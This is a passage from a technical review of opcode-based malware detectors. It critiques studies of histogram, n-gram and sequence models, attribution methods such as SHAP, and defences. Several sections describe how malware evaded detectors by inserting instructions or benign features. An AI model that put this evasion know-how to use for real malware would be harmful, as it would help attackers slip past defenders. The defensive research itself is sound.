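Researchers have also built many opcode detectors for Android. Most Android apps consist mainly of instructions for a virtual machine, not for a particular processor, which makes their opcodes easy to extract. Some detectors use a histogram of opcodes, some use n-grams, and others read the opcodes in order. Comparing them helps show what the counts themselves contribute.

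### From an app to counts or a sequence

Developers usually write Android apps in Java or Kotlin, and a compiler turns the source code into Dalvik bytecode, the instruction set of Android's virtual machine. In *N-gram Opcode Analysis for Android Malware Detection*, Kang, Yerima and colleagues (2016) extracted opcodes by disassembling the bytecode into one text file for each class, a unit of code that groups related methods (Java's term for functions). They collected n-grams from each method separately, so no n-gram spanned two methods.

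The bytecode file records where each method's code begins and how long it is, so disassembly rarely involves guessing which bytes are instructions. The opcode counts can still be incomplete, because they leave out any libraries of ordinary machine code in the app and any code it downloads after installation.

A Dalvik opcode is one byte, so a histogram of opcodes has at most 256 entries. Rathore, Sahay and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Malicious Android Applications*, found that 44 of the 256 possible values never occurred in about 11,000 apps. Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Feature and Model Importance in Android Malware Detection*, found 218 different opcodes in 124,000 apps, but 44,411 different pairs and about 35 million different sequences of five.

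A count model receives only the histogram, so it must give the same score to any two apps with identical counts. A sequence model receives the opcodes in order. Inserting a compare instruction after the add in the fragment from the first section (move, add, move, jump) changes a count model's input only by adding one compare and slightly reducing the other opcodes' shares. In a sequence model's input, the insertion also replaces the pair add-move with add-compare and compare-move, and shifts every later opcode by one place. An n-gram model's input includes the new pairs but not the change of position.

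### Histogram detectors

Canfora, Mercaldo and Visaggio (2015), in *Mobile Malware Detection using Op-code Frequency Histograms*, built a detector from six opcodes: move, jump, method call, conditional branch and two kinds of multi-way branch. They expected malware to have simpler logic than ordinary apps, because it only has to deliver its payload. Six of their eight features were each opcode's share of the combined count for all six. For the other two, they made an opcode histogram for every class in an app and measured the largest distance between any two histograms, using a different definition of distance for each feature. A low value was meant to show that the classes were similar.

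They tested the features on 5,560 trusted apps from Google Play and 5,560 malicious apps from Drebin, a public collection. (That makes 11,120 apps, although they give the total as 11,200.) Using ten-fold cross-validation, they reported an accuracy of 95%. The share of moves did surprisingly well alone, with a recall of 0.867, and correctly cleared 82.1% of the trusted apps. The share of method calls had a higher recall, 0.935, but only because the detector flagged most apps of either kind, clearing just 22.7% of the trusted ones.

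The 95% is hard to reconcile with the detailed results. The best model, a random forest that used move, jump and the two distances, flagged 97.1% of the malware and cleared 82.1% of the trusted apps. That gives an accuracy of 89.6% if there are equal numbers of each. The published precision and recall instead imply between two and three malicious apps for every trusted one, but the accuracy would still be only about 93%. The 95% may be the AUC, which was 0.946 for this model. The detector also wrongly flagged 18% of trusted apps, which is far too many for everyday use.

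The distance features may also measure differences in class size rather than program logic. They compare raw counts, so an app with one very large class and one tiny class gets a high value whatever its code does. Malware would get low values if it came in smaller apps. Canfora and colleagues acknowledge that their apps dated from 2012, that newer ones might give different results, and that inserted instructions could change the histograms.

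Rathore and colleagues used the full opcode histogram in 2021. They took the same 5,560 Drebin apps and added 5,592 benign apps downloaded from Google Play in the second half of 2018. A random forest reached 95.7% accuracy and a recall of 0.964, and wrongly flagged 4.9% of the benign apps. Keeping only the 30 opcodes that varied most lowered the accuracy to 94.5%. A linear model reached only 84.5% and flagged more than a quarter of the benign apps, so combinations of opcodes seem to carry much of the information.

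App size may also have mattered in this study. Rathore and colleagues divided the apps into two groups by their opcode counts, without using the labels. One group had 2,794 apps, over 98% of them benign, so it held about half of all the benign apps and only about 1% of the malware. The researchers seem to have used raw counts rather than each opcode's share of an app's total, because another grouping method in the same analysis used distances of 5,000 to 20,000, which are too large to come from shares. The nearly all-benign group therefore probably consists of large apps.

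Age could explain such a difference in size. Drebin appeared in 2014, so its malware was at least four years older than the benign apps, and apps may well have grown in the meantime. Compilers and popular libraries may have changed too. *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* (Fu, Pei and Tanha, 2026) cites an earlier study that traced the very high scores of some Android detectors to differences in the apps' dates, not their behaviour.

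### Presence or frequency

Kang and colleagues compared detectors that used the frequency of each n-gram with detectors that used only its presence. They tested n-grams of one to ten opcodes on 1,260 malicious and 1,260 benign apps. They first kept only the n-grams that met a fixed threshold for how informative they were about the label. Of the 214 single opcodes, 191 passed by frequency but only 29 by presence. This makes sense because almost every app contains a move instruction, so its presence barely helps distinguish malicious apps from benign ones. The relative gap was smaller for longer n-grams. Among runs of five opcodes, about 52,000 passed by frequency and 45,000 by presence.

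Their best F1 score, 98%, came from the presence of opcode triples. Presence did better overall, though frequency did well for single opcodes.

Muzaffar and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 while reassessing 18 earlier Android studies. Half of their 124,000 apps were malicious, and most of the apps dated from 2019 to 2021. The table gives the best accuracy for each type of model, usually achieved with sequences of five opcodes.

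| Model | Presence | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Support vector machine | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| Decision tree | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 83.2% | 79.1% |

Every model did slightly better with opcode presence than with opcode frequency, but the choice of model mattered much more. Muzaffar and colleagues found the same pattern for most of the other features they tried, and concluded that frequency generally adds nothing useful.

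An n-gram's frequency also shows whether it is present, so an ideal learner could never do worse with frequencies than with presence alone. These learners did worse, which suggests that the exact counts were mostly noise for them. For example, a large app has higher counts of nearly every n-gram, and a popular library adds the same n-grams to every app that includes it.

The result concerns longer runs of opcodes, where knowing whether a rare run occurs gives most of the information. It does not show that histograms of single opcodes are worthless, because nearly all apps contain the common opcodes and only their counts can distinguish one app from another. But it does weaken the case for collecting counts when a detector can use n-grams instead.

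Recording whether an opcode sequence is present, rather than how often it occurs, doesn't remove shortcuts either. In Kang and colleagues' study, nine of the ten highest-ranked five-opcode sequences occurred only in benign apps. Seven of the ten contain the same instruction, which copies an object reference out of a high-numbered register. Compilers need this instruction in methods with many variables, so these sequences may indicate long methods more than harmless intent.

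The ranking also depended heavily on the choice of benign apps. Jerome and colleagues published a top ten in 2014, using the same malware but different benign apps from Google Play. None of their ten runs appeared in Kang and colleagues' top ten. Six ranked between 11,770th and 25,662nd, and the other four did not pass the threshold. If the highest-ranked runs mainly described the malware, the two lists should have been more alike.

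Muzaffar and colleagues' collection is much larger, but its benign apps came from three app stores and its malware came largely from VirusShare, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell those sources apart. The 97.3% is therefore good evidence about how opcode presence compares with frequency, but weaker evidence about how well either would work on a phone.

The reassessment also included a neural network that reads opcodes in order. Its originally reported F1 score was 0.97, on about 7,400 apps. On the larger collection, its accuracy was 93.6%, lower than that of a single decision tree that used the presence of short opcode runs. Reading the whole sequence apparently gave this network no advantage.

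### Inserted instructions and a sequence model

Soi, Maiorca and colleagues (2023), in *Can you See me?*, tested how inserted instructions affect a sequence model, a neural network that McLaughlin and colleagues designed in 2017. The network represents each opcode as a short list of numbers and slides learned filters, each of which responds to a particular pattern, along the sequence. It then computes a malware score from the strongest responses.

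Soi and colleagues used about 10,000 apps from 2008 to 2022, half of them malicious. They trained the network on 80% of the apps and altered about 1,000 malicious ones in three ways. In the first, they inserted do-nothing instructions. In the other two, they used the network's scores to choose instructions that would make an app look less malicious. In one of these versions, the added instructions run without changing what the app does, and in the other they never run. The attacker in this experiment knows how the detector extracts and represents opcodes.

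The researchers ran about 30% of the altered apps in an emulator for a minute each to check that they still worked. This is a fairly light test, because a minute of automatic input is unlikely to reach every part of an app.

| Apps | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Plain do-nothing instructions | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Chosen instructions that run | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
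| Chosen instructions that never run | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

These figures come from the results table. In the text, Soi and colleagues instead report a recall of 0.93 for plain do-nothing instructions, and the same accuracy, precision and F1 score as for the original apps. But they also write that recall fell by 48% to 69% across the three alterations, which matches the table if they mean percentage points (0.93 − 0.45 = 0.48). The text's figures for do-nothing instructions are therefore probably a copying error.

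One row of the table is inconsistent with the others, however. Altering malware can't change the verdicts on benign apps, so every row should have the same number of false alarms. Precision and recall imply 11 or 12 false alarms per 100 malicious apps in three rows, but only about eight in the row for do-nothing instructions. At least one figure in that row must be wrong, so the 0.45 is less reliable than the other results.

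The discrepancy affects what the experiment shows. If recall fell to 0.45, a crude disturbance was enough to defeat the network, and choosing the instructions only lowered recall further. If recall stayed at 0.93, the attack depended on which instructions were chosen, as in Khasawneh and colleagues' hardware study, where random insertions had no effect. Soi and colleagues did not test random insertions, which would have helped to distinguish the two cases.

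Do-nothing instructions are also an odd substitute for random ones, because they are rare in ordinary Android apps. Soi and colleagues believe these apps contain none, but compilers sometimes insert one to align a table of data. A network trained on few examples of an instruction could respond to it almost arbitrarily.

### Why the failure may not involve counts

The insertions could have lowered the score even if the network did not rely on opcode frequencies. Besides changing those frequencies, they separated neighbouring instructions, which can break up a pattern that a filter had learned to recognise, and they created new patterns. The selection procedure favoured any instruction that lowered the score, whatever the reason.

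The network's design makes counts a less likely explanation. It keeps only each filter's strongest response over a stretch of code, so a second copy of a pattern in that stretch adds nothing. This makes it more like a detector that records whether a pattern is present than one that records how often it occurs.

The network also read at most 8,192 opcodes from each app. The average method had 12 lines, and the chosen insertions added four. In a long app, the inserted instructions would so fill about a quarter of the input and push a similar amount of original code past the limit. The detector might then miss malware simply because it never received the malicious part. A histogram of the whole app would not have this weakness.

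Soi and colleagues could have separated these effects by training a histogram model on the same apps and testing it on the same altered files. They did not make this comparison, so the fall in recall shows that the network was easy to evade but not which property of the opcode sequence it relied on.

### How visible the insertions are

A security company may have human analysts as well as automatic detectors, so Soi and colleagues also proposed a measure of how easily an analyst would notice inserted code. It runs from 0 for nearly invisible to 1 for obvious, and combines three parts:

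visibility = 0.4 × clarity + 0.2 × (1 − complexity) + 0.4 × (1 − connection)

Clarity describes how plainly the code is an addition. It is 1 if the insertion contains an explicit do-nothing instruction. Otherwise it depends on the number of added lines, a, and original lines, s, in each altered function:

clarity = average of eᵃ / (eᵃ + s)

Complexity measures how hard the insertion is to understand. It is 0 for single instructions, 0.33 for a condition or a function, 0.66 for a loop and 1 for something like recursion, where a function calls itself. Connection is 0 if the insertion uses none of the function's original variables, 0.5 if it uses one and 1 if it uses more. Complexity and connection both lower visibility, because complicated code that shares variables with its surroundings is harder to spot.

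Plain do-nothing instructions get the maximum of 1. With four lines added to an average of 12, both kinds of chosen insertion have a clarity of 0.82 and a connection of 1. They differ only in complexity, which gives 0.53 for the instructions that run and 0.46 for those that never run. Soi and colleagues conclude that instructions that never run may be the better choice against a detector and an analyst together, even though the detector catches more of them.

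They set the weights by hand, reasoning that clarity and connection are stronger signs of tampering than complexity, and left other weights to future work. Any positive weights would rank these three alterations in the same order, with the plain instructions most visible and the ones that never run least visible. But the gap of 0.07 between the two chosen kinds is the weight for complexity multiplied by 0.33, so its size is arbitrary.

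The formula for clarity is more questionable. Soi and colleagues chose an exponential so that the value would keep rising as the insertion grew, but it soon levels off instead. Adding six lines to a 12-line function already gives a clarity of 0.97, so adding 60 would score almost the same. Adding eight lines to a 1,000-line function gives 0.75, although an analyst could easily overlook them.

Soi and colleagues did not test the visibility measure on human analysts. In a second experiment, they inserted varying numbers of instructions and found that visibility rose as recall fell. Visibility rose because the formula gives longer insertions a higher clarity, so the rise doesn't show that people would notice them more. To check that, researchers would have to give analysts altered and unaltered apps and record how often and how quickly the analysts found the insertions. A high value is also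 weak evidence that software could find and remove the added code.

### Newer detectors and dated apps

*Feature-Centric Approaches to Android Malware Analysis*, a 2025 survey, lists opcode sequences, n-grams and histograms among the current ways of representing an app. Many newer detectors combine opcodes with other features, partly because opcodes alone are vulnerable to obfuscation (changes that make code harder to analyse). *DMLDroid* (Doan, Tien and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 12 Android detectors, none of which kept its normal performance on obfuscated or deliberately altered apps. It also describes CorDroid, a 2023 detector that combines a graph of sensitive function calls with a table of how often one opcode follows another. CorDroid did well on obfuscated apps, but its designers did not test it on malware altered to evade it.

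Fu and colleagues' 2026 detector is more directly relevant because they controlled for the apps' dates. They collected 40,000 apps from 2021 to 2024, one in ten of them malicious. They checked each app's recorded date against the date Android introduced the newest system function it used, since an app can't be older than a function it calls. At most 0.02% of the recorded dates failed.

The detector sorts opcodes into 17 categories and records only whether each run of three categories occurs, which gives 2,750 features. It also uses system function calls and permissions. A neural network learns a compact representation of each kind of feature without labels, and a linear model then classifies the apps. On 4,000 test apps from 2024, the detector had an accuracy of 98% and an F1 score of 89%. The F1 score is more informative, since a detector that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 90%.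 The detector performed best when it used all three kinds of feature.

All 400 malicious apps from 2024 went into the test set, so every 2024 app left for training was benign. A detector that had learned to treat new apps as harmless would have missed the malware in the test. This detector's good result is therefore evidence that it did not depend heavily on dates.

The detector could still have learned where the apps came from. All the benign apps came from Google Play. The archive that Fu and colleagues used has upload dates only for Google Play apps, and just 17 of the 400 malicious test apps had one, so most of the others probably came from elsewhere. The same mismatch between sources inflated an opcode detector's recall in Arp and colleagues' experiment.

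## Testing whether a detector relies on opcode counts

A detector relies on opcode counts if its verdicts would change when only the counts changed. Those counts are not necessarily a shortcut, since the XOR instructions in a cryptocurrency miner, for example, are part of the mining. Researchers have tested for this reliance by training classifiers on counts alone, varying the training files, calculating attributions and altering programs. Each method leaves different explanations open. Soi and colleagues, for example, defeated a sequence network by inserting instructions, but their result did not show whether the network had relied on the opcodes' counts, their order or their position in the app.

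### Classifiers that receive only counts

If a classifier that receives only opcode counts scores about as well as a detector that receives the full input, the detector's score is no evidence that it uses anything beyond those counts.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, applied this test to the related task of finding vulnerabilities in source code. The detectors they examined read one function and decide whether it contains a vulnerability. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier made of many small decision trees on how often each word occurs in a function. Word counts discard the structure of the code, much as an opcode histogram does, but they carry more information than opcode counts because the words include the names of variables and functions.

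The table gives F1 scores on three public datasets. The last column is the score a detector would get by flagging every function, calculated from the share of functions labelled vulnerable.

| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | Word counts alone | Best published detector | Flagging every function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

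The BigVul result is striking, especially since training and testing took half an hour on a laptop. The Devign score is less impressive, because flagging every function would do slightly better. Accuracy is more informative for that dataset. The word-count classifier was right 63% of the time, compared with 68% for the best detector and 52% for flagging nothing. On DiverseVul, word counts hardly helped.

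The BigVul scores are also suspect because many of the dataset's labels are wrong. Two researchers examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset, and only 39 of the 100 from BigVul contained the vulnerability. Programmers had changed the other 61 for reasons such as tidying the code or adapting it to a fix elsewhere. The best detector's F1 score of 0.96 requires a recall of at least 93%, so the detector must also have flagged most of the mislabelled functions. It had evidently learned to predict BigVul's labels, which often don't correspond to actual vulnerabilities.

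Risse and colleagues also found that none of the 151 truly vulnerable functions in their samples could be identified as vulnerable without looking at other code. For example, a function might crash if it received a zero, but the code that calls it might never send one. They conclude that high scores on these datasets probably come from spurious correlations. That seems right for BigVul, but a function can contain weak evidence of a flaw without proving it. Code that handles memory directly is riskier, and a classifier could reasonably use that. Duplicates could also explain the high scores. Earlier work found many repeated functions in datasets of this kind, and a classifier can use word counts to recognise a function from its training data.

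Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that the published detectors use such cues. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) examined whether models that could rely on a shortcut actually do. Their models read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw both sentences was right 91% of the time, while one that saw only one of them was right 70% of the time, because the people who wrote the examples had left clues in their wording.

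To test whether the second model depended on those clues, Srikanth and Rudinger took 300 examples that a simple model had answered correctly and rewrote the first sentence of each so that the right answer changed. A model that ignored the first sentence would have kept its old answer. The second model was right on about 73% of the rewritten examples, but on only 42% for one of the six kinds of change. It had learned to use both sentences, even though it could have done well on the training data using only one.

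If a classifier given only opcode counts performs poorly, that doesn't rule out a shortcut either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a model for the same language task that received the second sentence and one word of the first. It solved 15% of the examples that models given only the second sentence had got wrong. A shortcut can therefore depend on a combination of features that a partial classifier never receives, which in malware detection could be an opcode count together with a header field.

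Researchers have trained many malware classifiers on opcode counts alone, usually as detectors in their own right. Santos Grueiro's detector was almost as accurate with single opcodes as with pairs, so a detector that receives pairs could get nearly all of its accuracy from the counts of single opcodes. Other tests are needed to show whether it does. A detector whose only input is an opcode histogram must rely on counts, so the open question is what those counts reflect.

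### Changing the training files

Researchers can also weaken a suspicious correlation in the training files and retrain the model, as Mohammed and Zhang did with six mixtures of packed and unpacked programs. If the leading features or the errors change with the mixture, the correlation influenced what the model learned.

Chance is one alternative explanation, because two training runs on similar data can produce different models. Five runs of the same type of classifier on Mohammed and Zhang's second mixture produced four different leading features. A single run per mixture would have made it hard to distinguish the mixture's effect from this variation.

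Replacing unpacked benign programs with packed ones may also bring in different publishers, program sizes and packers, any of which could cause the change in results. Because the test trains a new model on each mixture, it shows how a training procedure responds to different data. It doesn't directly show what a detector already in use relies on, unless that detector's training data resembled one of the mixtures.

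If nothing changes, the model may still rely on a shortcut that the researchers didn't think to vary. They could not have found one such shortcut with the six mixtures, because none contained unpacked malware.

### Attribution to empty space

Unlike retraining, an attribution method examines the detector itself. In June 2025, Perasso and colleagues used one to measure how much two neural networks, MalConv and BBDNN, rely on parts of a Windows program that should be irrelevant to whether it is malicious. Both networks read a file's raw bytes rather than opcode counts.

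The irrelevant parts were the DOS header, the slack space and the overlay. The DOS header exists only for compatibility with an old operating system. Slack space is the unused room a compiler leaves between the sections of a file so that each begins at a suitable position. The overlay is any data after the last section. The researchers also measured the attribution to the compiled code for comparison.

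They used integrated gradients, which compares the file with a baseline, here an empty file consisting entirely of a special padding symbol. The method moves from the baseline to the real file in small steps (50 in this study) and records how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way:

attribution = (value in file − value in baseline) × average sensitivity along the path

A byte cannot change gradually, but both networks convert each byte into a short list of numbers, which can. Perasso and colleagues then calculated each region's share of the total:

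region's share = sum of squared attributions in the region / sum of squared attributions in the file

The shares are averages over 210 malicious and 210 benign files. The malware consisted of 30 files from each of seven types, including ransomware, keyloggers and cryptocurrency miners. The benign files came from the system folder of a new Windows 11 installation. Both networks had already been trained on the much larger EMBER dataset.

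| Network | Files | Code | Slack space | DOS header | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| MalConv | Malicious | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| BBDNN | Benign | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other shares from one. The overlay received nothing in any of the four rows.

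Code had the largest share throughout, but slack space came close in BBDNN's results for benign files. Perasso and colleagues summarise each network by subtracting the three irrelevant regions' shares from the code's share, which gives 0.29 for MalConv and 0.25 for BBDNN. (The averages in the table imply 0.23 for BBDNN, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) For BBDNN, the same subtraction gives 0.41 for malicious files and only 0.05 for benign ones.

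The most likely explanation is that the networks had learned something about how compilers lay out ordinary Windows software. However, the benign files all came from one company, so their slack space may be unusual. A baseline full of zeros might also give a different result. Slack space usually consists of zeros, which differ from the padding symbol in the empty file used as the baseline, so some of the attribution may reflect the presence of any content at that position.

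Squaring the attributions makes one byte with an attribution of 10 count as much as 100 bytes with an attribution of 1 each, so a few bytes can account for most of a region's share. Squaring also removes the sign, so the shares don't show whether slack space pushed a file towards a malicious or a benign verdict.

The zero for the overlay is probably uninformative. BBDNN reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file and MalConv only the first megabyte. According to Perasso and colleagues, 283 of the 420 files were too long for BBDNN and 100 were too long for MalConv, so the networks never received the ends of those files, where an overlay would be. Other files may have had no overlay. Code-signing certificates, which dominated most of Mohammed and Zhang's mixtures, are in the overlay, so the zero doesn't show that these networks would be unaffected by a certificate in the part of a file they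 read.

A large share of attribution to code doesn't show that a detector's decisions are well founded either. The researchers treated the first executable section as the code because much of the malware had renamed or removed the usual code section. In a packed file, that first section may contain an unpacking routine or compressed data. In an unpacked file, a network could be responding to patterns produced by a compiler, such as the run of push instructions that Mohammed and Zhang found. Attribution to a region shows where the influential bytes are, but a detector can rely on a shortcut in code as easily as in empty space.

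### A detector of benign apps

Attribution is simpler for a linear model because the weights show exactly how each feature affects the score. Cao, Badihi and colleagues (2020), in *On Benign Features in Malware Detection*, examined the weights of Drebin, an Android detector that shares its name with the malware collection. Drebin records whether an app has each of many features, such as permissions, system function calls and network addresses, but it does not use opcode counts.

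Cao and colleagues trained Drebin on 13,126 apps from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 9,426 from 2018 and 2019, with equal numbers of malicious and benign apps each year. It had a precision of 99% and a recall of 94%. But they found that its verdicts often depended on whether an app had features typical of benign apps, and that it tended to flag apps without them as malicious. Of the 200 most widely used features, 59 were more common in benign apps, and almost half of those were more common by 30 to 50 percentage points.

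A function for managing user accounts appeared in 50% of benign training apps and 2% of malicious ones. Drebin gave it the 12th-strongest benign weight. Adding this one feature to 4,404 malicious apps that Drebin had detected caused it to miss 127 of them.

Cao and colleagues suggest that malware authors have little reason to include conveniences such as account management or debug logging. App size could also explain part of the pattern. The average benign app was 9 to 13 megabytes, depending on the year, and the average malicious one was 3 to 5. Larger apps tend to have more features of every kind, so many features may look benign because the benign apps were larger.

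Malware can evade a detector that relies on benign features by adding those features while keeping everything it needs. Suppose an app's malicious features contribute +3 to its score and three common benign features have weights of −1.2 each. Adding all three lowers the score to −0.6, and the app escapes detection with its malicious features intact. Removing malicious features would be harder, since the malware may need them to work.

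Cao and colleagues measured this weakness in two experiments. In one, they added the features most common in benign apps to malware from the training set. With the false positive rate fixed at 1%, recall fell to 50% after 24 additions. In the other, they combined each malicious test app with a randomly chosen benign app, which added 39 features on average, and recall fell from 94% to 67%. They don't report checking whether the altered apps still worked, so the results show how the detector responds to a changed list of features.

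They then reduced the influence of benign features. Where a feature occurred in more benign than malicious training apps, they divided its value by the difference between the two numbers. The training procedure favours small weights, so a feature with a tiny value has little influence. Recall on unaltered apps was almost unchanged at 93%, and recall on the combined apps was 88%. A standard method that reduces the influence of all common features, whether benign or malicious, did not help, and its recall on the combined apps was 63%. The improvement therefore seems to have come from targeting the benign features.

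Drebin's features are either present or absent, so adding one does not change the others. With opcode shares, adding instructions that use one opcode lowers the share of every other opcode, so an attacker can also dilute the opcodes that indicate malware. Reducing the influence of benign opcodes on the detector would not prevent this.

### SHAP when features depend on one another

Most detectors are not linear, and many researchers explain them with SHAP, an attribution method from game theory. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026), Mohseni, Raff and Gaur argue that SHAP's results can mislead when features depend on one another. They note that packing affects opcode frequency, byte counts and measures of randomness together, so these features can carry the same information.

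SHAP imagines revealing a program's features one at a time and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected score. It averages the credit over every possible order. For a model with d features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

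The difficulty is in v(S), because the model needs a value for every feature, including those not yet revealed. Interventional SHAP takes the missing values from other programs, regardless of the revealed features, while conditional SHAP uses only values that are plausible given those features.

Opcode shares show the problem clearly because they must sum to one. Suppose a detector takes two inputs, the share of a program's instructions that are moves and the share that are not, and its score is twice the share of moves. The average program has 30% moves and a score of 0.60. The program being explained has 50% moves and a score of 1.00, so SHAP must divide the difference of 0.40 between the two inputs.

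Conditional SHAP gives all the credit to whichever share is revealed first. Revealing that moves make up 50% of the program raises the expected score by 0.40. Revealing that other instructions make up 50% raises it by the same amount, because the share of moves follows from it. Averaging over the two orders gives each share 0.20, although the detector never uses the share of other instructions.

Mohseni and colleagues prove the general result. If m features each determine the others and the model uses only one, conditional SHAP divides the credit equally among all m. A weaker dependence also gives credit to an unused feature. For a model that uses only feature B, the credit for an unused feature R with the value r is

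φ_R = ½ × [ expected score given R = r − average score ]

The sign of this credit depends on the dataset. Suppose an unused opcode tends to occur with a suspicious opcode in one collection of programs and with a harmless one in another. The same detector can then appear to treat the unused opcode as evidence that a program is malicious in the first collection and harmless in the second.

In the example, interventional SHAP attributes the full 0.40 to move instructions, which correctly describes the formula. But it does so by combining this program's 50% share of other instructions with the average program's 30% share of moves. These sum to 80%, while a real program's shares sum to 100%. A linear formula still gives a sensible answer for such an input, but a neural network or a set of decision trees was never trained on inputs like it, so its output may not be sensible.

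Interventional SHAP values also depend on how the detector's formula is written. Twice the share of moves always equals two minus twice the share of other instructions, but interventional SHAP assigns all the credit to moves under the first formula and to the other instructions under the second. The weights are ambiguous in the same way. In the first section's example, replacing the weights of +2, 0 and −6 with 0, −2 and −8 and adding a constant of 2 changes no program's score. It therefore makes little sense to say that the detector uses A and ignores B.

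Bhaduri, Ma and Janson (2025) describe the same difficulty in other fields in *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses*. Most tests of importance check whether a feature adds information once all the others are known. If the features are shares that sum to a constant, none of them does. Testing each share while ignoring the others creates the opposite problem, since one relevant share usually makes all the others look relevant too. Leaving out one share before testing works only if that share is irrelevant, which the analyst doesn't know in advance.

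*Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data* (2023) makes a similar point about measures that change one share while holding the rest fixed. Two such measures gave inconsistent results for three types of model on gut bacteria data, while a measure designed for shares gave consistent ones.

A share can also change when the underlying count does not. In *DeepCoDA*, Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) simulated patients in whom three kinds of gut bacteria multiplied during illness while a fourth stayed constant. A linear model trained on the amounts gave the constant kind a weight of zero, but one trained on shares gave it a large weight. Similarly, if every program contains exactly 100 move instructions, but malicious programs have 1,000 instructions in total and benign ones have 2,000, then moves make up 10% of malware and 5% of benign programs. The share of moves therefore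 separates the two classes perfectly. An analyst might conclude that malware moves more data, when the programs differ only in length.

Mohseni and colleagues tested their argument on three collections of Windows malware features, including two versions of EMBER. Their detectors were accurate, and the groups of features clearly depended on one another. They then duplicated 20 features in the older EMBER dataset. With one type of tree-based model, the total credit for the original features fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%, close to the 50% the theory predicts. Accuracy did not change. With many more copies, the loss stayed at around 40–50%, although the theory predicts it should approach 100%. A second type of model gave erratic results, with some groups of features losing over 80% of their credit and others gaining some.

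These figures are weaker evidence than the proofs. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detector as fixed, but a tree model must be retrained before it can use additional features, and they attribute the plateau to the trees making little use of the extra copies. The trees may therefore have used some of the copies in place of the originals. If so, SHAP correctly moved credit to the copies, and the experiment shows only that a cue can look less important when several features carry it. This still matters for opcode counts, because an analyst who sees small credits for 20 related opcodes could miss a strong reliance on the compiler that produced them.

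Mohseni and colleagues would keep SHAP as a limited diagnostic, provided that the data distribution is stated and someone who understands the files checks the results. Conditional SHAP can help identify features that carry information about the score, but these are not necessarily the features the detector uses.

### Changing the program

Altering a program while preserving its behaviour avoids some of these problems, because the result is a real program with opcode shares that can occur in practice. Recompilation is one way to do this, and van Rijsbergen showed that it can change the opcode counts considerably. If a detector's verdict also changes, the verdict depends on something besides behaviour.

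If recompiling a program changes a detector's verdict, it is hard to tell whether opcode counts are the reason, because recompiling can also change the program's instruction order, length and library code. Inserting instructions has similar side effects. A control, such as the random insertions that Khasawneh and colleagues used, can rule out some of the possible explanations.

If altering a program's opcode counts changes the detector's verdict, that doesn't show that the original counts were a shortcut. The detector may also rely on opcode counts even if its verdict stays the same, because the alteration may have been too small to matter or may have affected opcodes that the detector ignores.

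### The claim that each test can support

| Test | Positive result | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Counts alone | A classifier given only counts scores nearly as well as the full detector | The detector could get most of its score from counts |
| Changed training files | Leading features or errors change with the mixture, repeatedly | The correlation, or something that changed with it, affects what this training procedure learns |
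| Attribution | Opcode counts, or a region of the file, receive a large share of the credit | The score is associated with those features, given the chosen method, baseline and data |
| Controlled change to the program | The verdict changes although the behaviour does not | The verdict depends on at least one of the properties that changed |

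## Detectors designed to discount inserted instructions

Khasawneh and colleagues' remedies for hardware detectors, retraining and random switching, keep the same features but change the detector to make evasion harder. Other designs are meant to make insertions ineffective from the start. Some clean the file before reading it, some prevent additions from lowering the malware score, and others compare what code does instead of how often each opcode occurs.

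### Cleaning the file first

A Windows program file has space the program never uses, and a detector that reads the whole file also reads whatever someone puts there. In *Burning the Adversarial Bridges*, Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed removing this material before extracting features. They cut off data after the last section, strip header and debugging information the program doesn't need to run, and reset the unused bytes between sections to a fixed value.

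The detectors' training set contained 6,000 benign files and 6,000 malicious files first seen between 2017 and 2019. The test set contained 2,817 other benign files and 3,000 malicious files from 2020. The malicious test files were also altered by changing the header, adding benign data at the end, overwriting the bytes between sections, or adding whole sections from benign files.

The table gives each detector's recall when it wrongly flags 1% of benign files. The first detector uses the EMBER features, which include byte histograms, strings and header fields. The second uses a subset of those features, chosen so that additions to a file should not lower its score. The third is Abusnaina and colleagues' own design, which represents each section of a file separately.

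| Detector | Cleaning | Unaltered | Data added at end | Sections added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | No | 54.5% | 2.4% | 30.7% |
| EMBER | Yes | 24.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% |
| Monotonic EMBER | No | 33.7% | 33.7% | 17.8% |
| Monotonic EMBER | Yes | 27.9% | 27.9% | 26.7% |
| Separate sections | No | 50.5% | 50.5% | 48.9% |
| Separate sections | Yes | 51.7% | 51.7% | 51.3% |

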